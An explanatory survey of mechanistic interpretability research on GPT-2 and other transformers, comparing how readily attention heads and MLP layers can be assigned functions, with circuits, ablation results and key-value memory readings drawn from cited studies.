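# Why functional analysis works less well on MLP layers than on attention heads in transformers

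## What functional analysis is and the transformer parts it is applied to

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Training sets the model's weights automatically, so a finished model comes with no explanation of how it makes its predictions. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find that explanation.

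Much of the field's work on language models is circuit research. Researchers pick a behaviour, such as continuing "1 2 3" with "4", and look for its circuit, the subset of the model's components and connections that carries it out. Connectivity analysis finds which components matter for the behaviour and which feed into which. Functional analysis then determines what each component does, such as finding the most recent number in the text. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing several attention heads and one MLP layer. Functional analysis has worked much better on the heads, although the MLP layers hold most of the weights in the blocks.

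### The residual stream, attention heads and MLP layers

At each token position a transformer keeps one vector, which in GPT-2 Small (a 2019 OpenAI model and the field's usual test subject) is a list of 768 numbers. The vector starts out as a representation of the token itself. Every component reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A GPT-2 block adds to it twice, first from its heads and then from its MLP layer:

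h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Layer normalisation rescales the vector before each attention head or MLP layer reads it. After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Because the heads and MLP layers only add to the vector, the final vector is the starting vector plus all of their outputs.

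An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights that sum to one over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of transformed vectors from those positions to the residual stream. The grid of weights is called the head's attention pattern. Some of the head's parameters set this pattern, and others set what the head copies. For instance, a head that puts nearly all its weight on the preceding token passes information about each token one position to the right. Researchers number heads by block and then by place within the block, counting from zero, so head 9.1 is the second head in the tenth block.

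An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on each position by itself and moves nothing between them. Leaving out constant terms, the plain version is

MLP(x) = W_out·σ(W_in·x)

The matrix W_in expands the vector x, from 768 numbers to 3,072 in GPT-2 Small. The function σ then acts on each of those numbers separately, and W_out maps the result back down to 768. GPT-2's σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into something close to zero. This bend is essential. Without it the two matrices would multiply into one, and the layer could do no more than a single matrix does. Newer models, among them the Llama and Qwen families, use a gated version:

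MLP(x) = W_down·(σ(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x))

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so that one reading of x scales another.

A neuron is one coordinate of the long hidden vector inside an MLP layer. In a plain MLP, neuron i has input weights w_i (a row of W_in), an activation a_i = σ(w_i·x) and output weights v_i (a column of W_out). It adds a_i·v_i to the residual stream, and the layer's output is the sum of these terms over all neurons. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, g_i and u_i, and its activation is σ(g_i·x)·(u_i·x), which can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

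Each neuron in an MLP layer responds when the input x points in a certain direction and pushes the residual stream in another, so the layer could in principle be described by listing these pairs of directions. But the list would be long. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, while its 12 MLP layers contain 36,864 neurons. A researcher can treat an MLP layer as one unit or as thousands, but neither unit is close to a head in size. One MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has about 4.7 million weights, as many as 24 heads, while a single neuron has 1,536.

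Researchers currently use both whole MLP layers and single neurons as units of analysis. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) counts a whole MLP layer as one node of the model's graph. *S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts each neuron as a separate node, alongside the attention heads.

### Finding a component and saying what it does

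The distinction between connectivity and function comes from *Locating Cross-Task Sequence Continuation Circuits in Transformers* (Lan and Barez, 2023), which sorts the field's methods by it. Connectivity methods find important components and connections by interfering with the model and measuring the effect on its performance. Functionality methods assign a meaning to a component, for instance by inspecting a head's attention pattern or the tokens its output makes more likely. Lan and Barez call the split a heuristic, since results from either kind of method can inform the other. They also point out that ACDC, an early program for finding circuits automatically, automates only the connectivity part.

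Three years later, Zheng and colleagues still describe the two stages as the usual practice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, adds a step before functional analysis and one after it. Researchers must first choose the units into which to divide the network and, after the analysis, test the descriptions, which until then are only hypotheses. The choice of units is easy to overlook with attention heads, because the architecture supplies a workable unit, but it is much of the problem with MLP layers.

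A good result in connectivity analysis can leave the function wide open. Rai and colleagues show this with the usual measure of a circuit's quality, faithfulness, which in their version is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, measured for the circuit (C), for the full model (G) and for the model with every circuit component ablated (∅). A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. They built a dataset of which half was addition and half was "entity binding", questions such as which object is in box D, and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. A circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, so the two tasks clearly depend on different machinery. The mixed circuit had simply collected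 both sets of parts: 15% of its connections also appeared in the addition circuit only, 55% in the entity-binding circuit only, and 28% in both. Nothing in its faithfulness score would have alerted anyone to this.

Zheng and colleagues object to finding the important components first and working out what they do afterward. They argue that a component matters because of its function, so the search should use information about function from the start. Their program alternates between the two steps. On an acronym-completion task in GPT-2, it found circuits whose removal cut accuracy by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for circuits found by the best competing method.

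The drawback is a very limited notion of function. The program sorts nodes into two classes, those that transform information and those that pass it on, by measuring how much each node changes the similarities between tokens. This measure captures even less for a neuron, whose output is one number per token. The cosine similarity between two single numbers can only be +1 or −1, so the score depends on the activations' signs and not their sizes. The richer roles that the program cites from earlier circuits, such as "name mover" and "previous token", all belong to attention heads.

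### Ablation, the logit lens and top-activating examples

A readout is any procedure that turns a component's weights or activity into a description of its function. Three techniques appear in almost every circuit study, and they differ in which side of a component they show.

Ablation replaces a component's activity with zero, its average, or its activity on another input. The rest of the model then runs as normal, and the researcher measures how much performance falls. Ablation is mainly a connectivity method, but depending on the replacement, it can also reveal something about the content a component carries. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of inserting activity from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the output shifts from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information that separates the two countries. Replacing a component that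 carries only what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city, will have no effect. The replacement can also put the model into a state that never occurred in training, and then some of the drop in performance reflects the intervention more than the component's normal function.

The logit lens analyzes outputs. It takes a vector from the middle of the model, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as though the last block had already run, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Applied to the residual stream after each block, it gives a series of provisional predictions. Applied to the output of a single head, MLP layer or neuron, it lists the tokens that component promotes. Sharkey and colleagues stress that this captures only a direct effect on the prediction. A component whose output is used by later components may yield a meaningless list and still be indispensable. *Mechanistic?*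 (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, counts the logit lens among the methods that researchers have faulted for giving a largely incomplete causal explanation.

Top-activating examples show which inputs a neuron responds to. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, collects the passages where the neuron is most active, and reads them for a common theme. The method takes little effort and works on any unit, but researchers use it most on neurons. Its evidence is only correlational, and readers tend to find the themes they expect. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited by Sharkey and colleagues, found that annotators gave the same internal direction in BERT, an early Google language model, dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. People can also find plausible themes for directions chosen at random, so a plausible theme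 is poor evidence that the unit is a real part of the computation. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are even harder to interpret this way.

### The circuit that continues a sequence

Lan and Barez applied these methods to GPT-2 Small on three tasks: continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. A typical prompt begins "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3.", continues with two more names paired with 4 and 5, and ends with "Elizabeth born in". The correct next token is 6. They measured performance as the logit of the correct token minus that of a wrong one, and ablated components by replacing their activity with their activity on prompts whose sequence members were chosen at random. To find each circuit, they removed heads one at a time, from the last block to the first and then back again, and kept a removal if about 80% of the original performance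 remained. They assigned four heads from the resulting circuits roles specific to continuing sequences.

Head 1.5 links tokens of a similar kind, attending from numerals to earlier numerals and from months to earlier months. Head 4.4 looks similar at first, so Lan and Barez separated the two using prompts with the months in order and the numerals scrambled. Head 1.5 still connected numerals to numerals, but head 4.4 connected only the months, so head 4.4 seems to detect members that are adjacent in a sequence. Head 7.11 attends to preceding tokens and, at the end of the prompt, attends more to recent sequence members than to older ones.

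Head 9.1 attends almost entirely to the last member of the sequence, and its output favours the member that comes next. A test of this skipped the attention step, passed single tokens through the part of the head that determines what it copies, and applied the unembedding matrix. Given "78", the top three tokens were 79, 80 and 81. For numerals up to 100, the next number was among the top five tokens in 87% of cases, compared with an average of about 3% across all heads. For number words, the figure was 91%.

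The role does not fit head 9.1 perfectly. Given "August", the head promotes "eighth" and "ninth" but never "September", yet ablating it badly damages performance on the months task. The same test also found no clear counterpart for descending sequences. Several heads produced the previous number in 50 to 60% of cases, but none stood out as 9.1 does. Lan and Barez suspect that several components share this function.

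A role inferred from an attention pattern alone would also deserve less trust. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected heads by their attention patterns in three models with about a billion active parameters each, then compared the effect of ablating them with that of ablating random heads from the same blocks. On successor sequences (days, months, ordinals and numbers), ablating the selected heads in Pythia 1B lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points and ablating random ones lowered it by 21, a gap well within the spread between random draws. In OLMoE, another of the three models, the drops were 2 points for the selected heads and 21 for random ones. Xu warns that such comparisons are noisy when the heads are in the earliest blocks, where almost any ablation hurts accuracy. The evidence for head 9.1's role is stronger because its pattern, output and ablation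 effect mostly agree.

The largest effect in block 9 comes from the MLP layer, however. These are the losses that Lan and Barez recorded when they ablated one component and left the rest of the model whole:

| Component ablated | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 9.1 | 9% | 30% | 44% |
| MLP 9 | 71% | 84% | 84% |
| MLP 0 | 63% | 96% | 85% |

Their main text gives a larger drop from removing MLP 9, at more than 90%. Inside the pruned circuits, removing head 9.1 causes a drop of between 28% and 43%. For numerals, that is several times its effect in the full model, probably because other components in the full model can compensate for its removal. An MLP layer has 24 times as many weights as a head, so the comparison is uneven, but MLP 9 is central to the task on any of these figures. Lan and Barez suggest that MLP 0 matters because it acts as a second stage of embedding,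 preparing tokens for later components. They propose that MLP 9 does most of the computation of the next member, with head 9.1 perhaps only boosting the result or serving as a backup.

The evidence for that role comes mainly from the logit lens. On the prompt about Anne and Chelsea, the top token after MLP 8 is 5, the last number in the text, and 6 is second. After MLP 9, 6 is the top token and stays there through the final layer. The same switch from the last member to the next occurs in 1,531 of 1,536 such numeral prompts, 97% of the month prompts and 91% of the number-word prompts. Among the number-word exceptions, when the answer is "seven", the word is already the top token after MLP 8. When the answer is "ten", the top token after MLP 9 is the numeral 10, and the word replaces it only in a later block. Lan and Barez conclude that MLP 9 is more than a lookup table for next members and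 that the task may be spread over several components.

These readings show roughly when the answer appears but very little about how the model computes it. If they describe the residual stream, as logit-lens readings usually do, then the heads of block 9, including head 9.1, also act between the reading after MLP 8 and the one after MLP 9, so head 9.1 may cause some of the switch.

Studying individual neurons helped only a little. In an early version of the study, the researchers reversed ablation by running the model on a corrupted prompt and restoring the original activity of one neuron at a time to measure how much of the right answer came back. Two neurons stood out, number 934 in MLP 9 and number 1721 in MLP 10. Top-activating examples for the second include a table of monthly accounts, with strong activity near the figures. So it has something to do with numbers, but the examples don't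 show whether it detects numbers or helps to add one to them. Each neuron accounted for only part of the effect on the logits. Lan and Barez took this as a sign that neurons perform the task in combination, but they did not identify the combinations.

Head 9.1 and MLP 9 are in the same block and contribute to the same behaviour. An attention pattern and a few matrix products were enough to describe the head's role in one sentence, and anyone can check that description on a hundred numerals. MLP 9 matters more to the behaviour, but the same kind of effort yielded only a location and two neurons loosely connected to numbers. Why do readouts that work on the head reveal so little about the MLP layer?

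## What makes attention heads readable, and how far the reading can be trusted

Attention heads are readable largely because their computation, unlike that of an MLP layer, splits into two parts that researchers can examine separately. One part determines where the head reads, and the other determines what it copies.

### The two parts of a head

The query-key part sets the attention pattern. At every position, the head multiplies the residual stream vector x by one matrix, W_Q, to get a query and by another, W_K, to get a key. In GPT-2 Small, queries and keys are lists of 64 numbers. The score for reading from position j while standing at position i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, and a function called softmax turns the scores into the attention weights A_ij:

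s_ij = (W_Q·x_i)·(W_K·x_j) / √64

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

where k runs over position i and all earlier positions. The output-value part then multiplies each x_j by a value matrix W_V, mixes the results in the proportions A_ij, and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix W_O. Nothing nonlinear happens between W_V and W_O, so they act as a single matrix, W_OV = W_O·W_V. At position i the head adds

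Σ_j A_ij·W_OV·x_j

to the residual stream. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", it adds 0.9·W_OV·x_Mary + 0.1·W_OV·x_John.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this way of writing attention. It also showed that, although software usually computes the heads in a block together, they are equivalent to independent heads whose outputs are added. A researcher can therefore study each head separately.

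The attention pattern records which positions the head's information came from. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and leaves no such record. Once the pattern is fixed, the head's output is also linear in its inputs, so it can be divided exactly among the source positions. Each x_j is itself a sum of earlier outputs, so the division can continue back through the model. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) presents a tool that automatically carries the division from one attention layer to an earlier one. The nonlinearity σ prevents the same division through an MLP layer.

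Another help is that W_OV has low rank. In GPT-2 Small it is a 768 × 768 matrix, but everything the head moves has to pass through 64 numbers, so the head can read at most 64 independent directions and write at most 64. Researchers can also translate the matrix into tokens by placing it between the embedding matrix W_E, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix W_U:

M = W_U·W_OV·W_E

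For every pair of tokens, M shows how much the head raises the logit of the second when it attends to the first. The successor test on head 9.1 used this kind of reading. A similar product with W_Q and W_K gives an attention score for every pair of tokens. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, so one person can look at all of them.

When we read a head from M, we assume that the residual stream at the source still resembles the token's embedding. In GPT-2 Small, researchers often pass the embedding through the first MLP layer before applying W_OV, so even this reading depends on an MLP layer that they treat as a black box. Fixing the attention pattern also leaves unexplained why the head attended where it did, and that part of the computation is nonlinear.

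A large attention weight also doesn't show that the source token mattered, since W_OV may map its vector to nearly zero. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review several results that undermined the early use of attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could produce the same predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little, while removing others sometimes caused complete failure.

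Elhage and colleagues developed their framework on models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They left MLP layers out partly for simplicity and partly because they had had much less success understanding them.

### The heads that find an indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied these readouts to a full language model, GPT-2 Small. It studied how the model continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases, and the average difference is 3.56.

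They worked backwards from the output using a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced what one head sent along chosen paths with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the model's preference for the right name shrank, the head mattered along that path. They then looked at the head's attention pattern and designed tests of its suspected role. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

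| Class | Reads from | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The preceding token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate token | First "John", from the second | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | The token after the first "John", from the second | Sends much the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Second "John", from the end | Makes the name movers attend less to "John" |
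| Name mover | "Mary", from the end | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | "Mary", from the end | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Varies | Copies the answer if the name movers are ablated |

The evidence is strongest for the three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. On average they put 59% of their attention on the correct name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also simulated perfect attention to one name by passing it through W_OV and the unembedding matrix. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They had less evidence for the duplicate token and induction heads, which they tested on random sequences of tokens without a fuller analysis of the heads' weights, for lack of time.

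When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. The roles they assigned to the heads also led to a successful prediction. If the circuit finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary", the correct answer, should cause more errors. On such prompts, GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

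The circuit did less well on a harder test, which checked whether it was complete. If it is, removing some of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. This was roughly true for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the worst sets found some where the logit differences of the circuit and the full model were up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The full model can evidently do the task in ways that the 26 heads don't include.

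The circuit also doesn't explain what the MLP layers do. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well after they removed any one MLP layer except the first, but failed when they removed all the later ones together. They did not investigate further. The task is to find a name and copy it, which is the kind of work attention does, so heads are probably at their most readable here. In the sequence tasks that Lan and Barez studied, by contrast, the model had to compute the answer, and an MLP layer was central.

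Later researchers could refine the description because the heads' matrices divide into simple pieces. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) examined how the S-inhibition heads communicate with name mover 9.9. The researchers first measured how strongly one head's whole output matrix overlaps with what the other head reads, but heads known to interact scored no higher than random ones. They then used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix of rank 64 as a sum of 64 pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A single piece of head 8.6 stood out, scoring five standard deviations above the average. Deleting the highest-scoring piece of an S-inhibition head usually weakened the name mover's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%.

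Moving the output of head 8.10 along one such direction switched the name mover between avoiding the first name and avoiding the second, whatever the names were, so the signal is a kind of pointer. Kissane and colleagues found that in these prompts it responds to whether the repeated name originally came before or after the word "and". They ran prompts with different names and extra filler text, which kept only this relation to "and", and took the outputs of the two attention layers with induction heads. Inserting those outputs into the original run preserved 93% of the logit difference. Outputs from prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%.

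### One head across general text

A role found on one kind of sentence may be a small part of what a head does. The negative name movers looked especially odd because they worked against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on OpenWebText, an open dataset of the kind of web text used to train GPT-2. The paper concluded that the head mainly suppresses copying, a role that has little to do with names. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely.

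They began with the 5% of completions where removing the head did the most harm, and 80% of a sample of these fitted the description. They then checked the weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, the head's query-key part gives the token its highest score when the model is predicting that token.

Their most demanding test deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. From each source token they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that same token's logit, and they kept it only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Everything else became an average. They compared the model's predictions with the originals using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

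effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

Here D_kept is the average divergence when only copy suppression is kept, and D_removed is the divergence when the head's whole direct effect on the output is removed. The result was 76.9%.

This is unusually strong evidence for a description of a head, because the test covers ordinary text and measures how much the description leaves out. The test is still somewhat lenient. It keeps the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't check whether the description can predict how strongly the head will act. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly when, or how much, copy suppression occurs.

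### Heads that take over after ablation

Wang and colleagues ran into a different problem when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the circuit to fail, because other heads had started to copy the answer. They called the eight most influential of these "backup name movers" for what they do when other heads are missing, but the eight had not all behaved alike before the ablation. Four had resembled ordinary name movers, two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the first occurrence of the repeated name, and one had seemed to follow the subjects of clauses.

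Copy suppression explains some of this recovery. Without the name movers, the model predicts the answer less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less and its logit rises again. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery in later heads to this effect in heads 10.7 and 11.10. The backup heads attend less to a name that a name mover has already copied, so they attend to it more when the name movers are ablated. It is unclear exactly what they detect. Removing the most obvious signal, the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit, had little effect on most of them.

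Ablation can therefore make a head look dispensable when it normally produces most of the behavior being studied. Researchers can still identify a name mover's role from its attention pattern and W_OV. They have fewer other ways to examine an MLP layer, so a misleading ablation result would be harder to notice there.

### Inferring functions from weights alone

If a head's weights show its role, researchers should be able to find roles without first choosing a task. Elhelo and Geva (2024) tried this in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, on six models with up to 70 billion parameters. They collected token pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital and adjective to comparative. For each head, they computed the table M and counted how often the second member of a pair was among the top tokens for the first, usually the top 10, or the top 25 in the Llama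 models. They classified a head as implementing a relation if this happened for at least 15% of the pairs.

The scores from the weights mostly agreed with the heads' outputs on real prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B the correlations were between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. They were weaker for some, and for a word's last letter the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt. Elhelo and Geva also removed the highest-scoring heads for each relation, up to 150 of them. These are some of the resulting accuracies in Pythia 12B, where the last column shows how the same removal affected tasks based on other relations:

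| Relation | Full model | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

The country-to-capital result is surprisingly specific, considering that the researchers selected the heads without running the model. Removing the heads for comparatives, however, also considerably worsened performance on other tasks.

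Elhelo and Geva then looked for patterns without the list of relations. For each of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, they gave GPT-4o the 30 tokens that W_OV amplified most, along with the five tokens that the head promoted in response to each. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads. The share was 60 to 96% in middle and upper layers, but 20 to 60% in the early and last layers. In 80% of the cases that human judges also assessed, GPT-4o agreed with them about whether a pattern existed.

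This is the closest anyone has come to reading functions off all of a model's heads at once, but it shows only what a head would write after attending to a token, not when it attends there. It also misses any function that does not reduce to pairs of tokens, such as one that depends on position. That may be why early heads, which prepare information for later components, were harder to describe.

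### Heads with several functions

Elhelo and Geva found all the name movers and negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 Small. But each of those heads also had other functions, and 25 other heads performed similar operations. Some heads had relations from more than one broad category, such as translation and factual knowledge. They made up from 11% (Llama-3.1 70B) to 38% (GPT-2 XL) of the heads with at least one of the 20 relations.

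Kissane and colleagues reached a much higher figure, concluding that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small perform at least two different tasks. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activity as a sum of a few learned features, on the combined head outputs of each layer. They then measured how much each head contributed to each feature and read the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads.

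They confirmed this for head 10.2 without the autoencoder. The head's features suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and also helps to complete web addresses. On separate test sets for the two tasks, ablating it did more damage than ablating any other head in its layer. The method also distinguished two heads that had shared a label, 5.1 and 5.5. Both are induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current text and attend to what came next. Head 5.1 mainly does this when at least two preceding tokens match, while 5.5 needs only one. When Kissane and colleagues broke the longer matches in real text, 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

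The 90% estimate is rough because it depends on a person judging whether ten features belong together. Suppressing a repeated "Adobe" and a repeated "Beijing" could count as one function or two. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, for which this choice is hard. Earlier work had linked the head to multiple-choice questions, but none of its top-activating examples contained one. Across different texts, the head seemed to find and copy whatever the model had marked as relevant, but the features involved in one kind of text were never active in another. Luger and colleagues lean towards calling this one function, but say they lack a description precise enough to test.

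Another head had three clearer behaviours. Earlier work had found that it helps to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also joins the pieces of long words and links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". These behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's activity, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that they are distinct. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from its attention patterns or features.

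Labels based on attention patterns can also be too simple. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, rechecked head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, which earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

### Whether heads are easier than neurons

Sharkey and colleagues take results like these to mean that interpreting individual heads works no better than interpreting individual neurons. As evidence that heads have several functions, they cite a study of head 1.4 in a four-layer model without MLP layers. In some contexts the head works as an induction head, in others it attends to recent tokens, and in code it attends from one line break to an earlier one with deeper indentation. When the researchers forced the head to attend only to the start of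 the text at the position where each behaviour mattered, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 25% on induction prompts, from 100% to 4% on indentation prompts, and from 100% to 80% on prompts that needed a recent token.

Together with the survey by Kissane and colleagues, this is good evidence that a head is not a natural unit with a single purpose, but weaker evidence that heads are as hard to read as neurons. A head with several functions can still be readable one function at a time. The same experiments could separate the behaviours of head 1.4 because its attention pattern showed which one was active at each position. A description of head 10.7 accounts for three-quarters of the head's direct effect on ordinary text, and the functions that Elhelo and Geva read from weights predicted which tasks would fail.

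Luger and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this difference. A head can write in many directions, so it can put unrelated results where later components can read them separately. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to several unrelated things, later components can distinguish them only by using the activity of other neurons.

But they also argue that heads are harder to visualise than neurons, partly for the same reason. A complete description of a head has to cover many directions, two interacting parts and a whole stretch of text, while a neuron has one activation per token and one output direction. Researchers can replace an MLP layer, imperfectly, with simpler units of that kind, but Luger and colleagues say that no equivalent exists for attention. Existing methods for attention layers simplify the output side but leave the query-key side as complicated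 as before.

The right unit might also be a group of heads. The experiments in *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* used small transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors. The models kept the factors in separate directions of the residual stream, but some heads served several factors, and some factors needed several heads. Individual attention patterns could look meaningless even when the heads together carried out exactly the computation that theory predicted. Luger and colleagues suspect that this also happens in real language models, but know of no confirmed example.

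Labelling heads and MLP layers with the same procedure and comparing the results would be the obvious way to settle the dispute. Haklay and colleagues came close to doing this. They gave an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out by experiment what each one does. A second model compared the agent's descriptions with those of the original researchers. The agent did fairly well, but Claude had memorised at least the indirect-object circuit, which makes that result hard to interpret. But the scores are averages for each circuit and do not separate heads from MLP layers. Of the 143 components, 139 were heads and four were MLP layers, all from a single circuit.

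They also proposed a test that needs no human labels. It swaps the query-key or output-value matrices of two heads and measures how much the model's predictions change. Heads with the same function should be nearly interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the researchers' own groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 for how well they matched the swap results, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published labels thus capture some real structure, but only modestly. Haklay and colleagues ran this test only on heads.

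The claim that heads are easier to analyze therefore rests on separate studies of heads and MLP layers. The list of named heads is long partly because heads are readable and partly because that is where researchers have looked. Wang and colleagues, for instance, did not try to describe the MLP layers in their circuit.

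## MLP layers as key-value memories and as single units in circuits

The best-known way to read an MLP layer starts from the sum over its neurons. With k_i for neuron i's input weights and v_i for its output weights, that sum is

MLP(x) = Σ_i σ(k_i·x)·v_i

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed reading this sum as a memory. Each k_i is a key, which has a large dot product with x when the text so far contains a certain pattern. Each v_i is a value, which favours certain tokens. For example, one neuron might respond to phrases about a period of time that end in "a" and favour "while" as the next word.

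The transformer's inventors had already compared MLP layers to key-value memories in 2017, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). The formulas match, except that an explicit key-value memory passes its dot products through a softmax, so that the weights on the values sum to one, and an MLP layer does not. Researchers still start from this decomposition into keys and values, as in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), and it also works for gated layers. Geva and colleagues went further by trying to find out what the keys and values of a real model contain.

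### What the keys respond to

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a model with 16 MLP layers of 4,096 neurons each, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. The researchers picked ten random neurons from each layer, 160 in all, and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"). Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most. They noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 and classified it as shallow (such as a repeated word) or semantic (such as a shared topic).

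The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and 65 to 80% of the texts fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9 (counting from one). One neuron in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upward the patterns were more often semantic, such as a neuron in layer 16 that responded to passages about television shows. Deleting the last word of a text changed the activations less in the upper layers, which is consistent with those keys depending less on exact wording.

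These figures overstate how interpretable the keys are. Three texts out of 25 is a low threshold for counting a pattern, and an average of 3.6 patterns per key suggests that many keys are polysemantic. Geva and colleagues argued that three matches would be unlikely among randomly drawn sentences, but the texts that most activate a random direction can also look coherent.

A later test, reported in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. One annotator read the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons. Eight responded to a concept and six to something superficial, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Ye and colleagues also had a language model summarise each neuron's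 texts and use the summary to predict where the neuron would be active. The predictions scored 0.71 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.68 for neurons with random weights. The gap was wider in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.75 against 0.66.

### What the values favour

If a neuron stores a pattern along with what usually comes next, its value should favour the token that follows the text that activates the neuron most strongly. Geva and colleagues checked this for every neuron in the model. The value's top token almost never matched the next token in layers 1 to 10, and the match rate rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. Chance would give 0.0004%, so keys and values are clearly related in the upper layers, but the strict key-value reading still fails for more than 96% of neurons.

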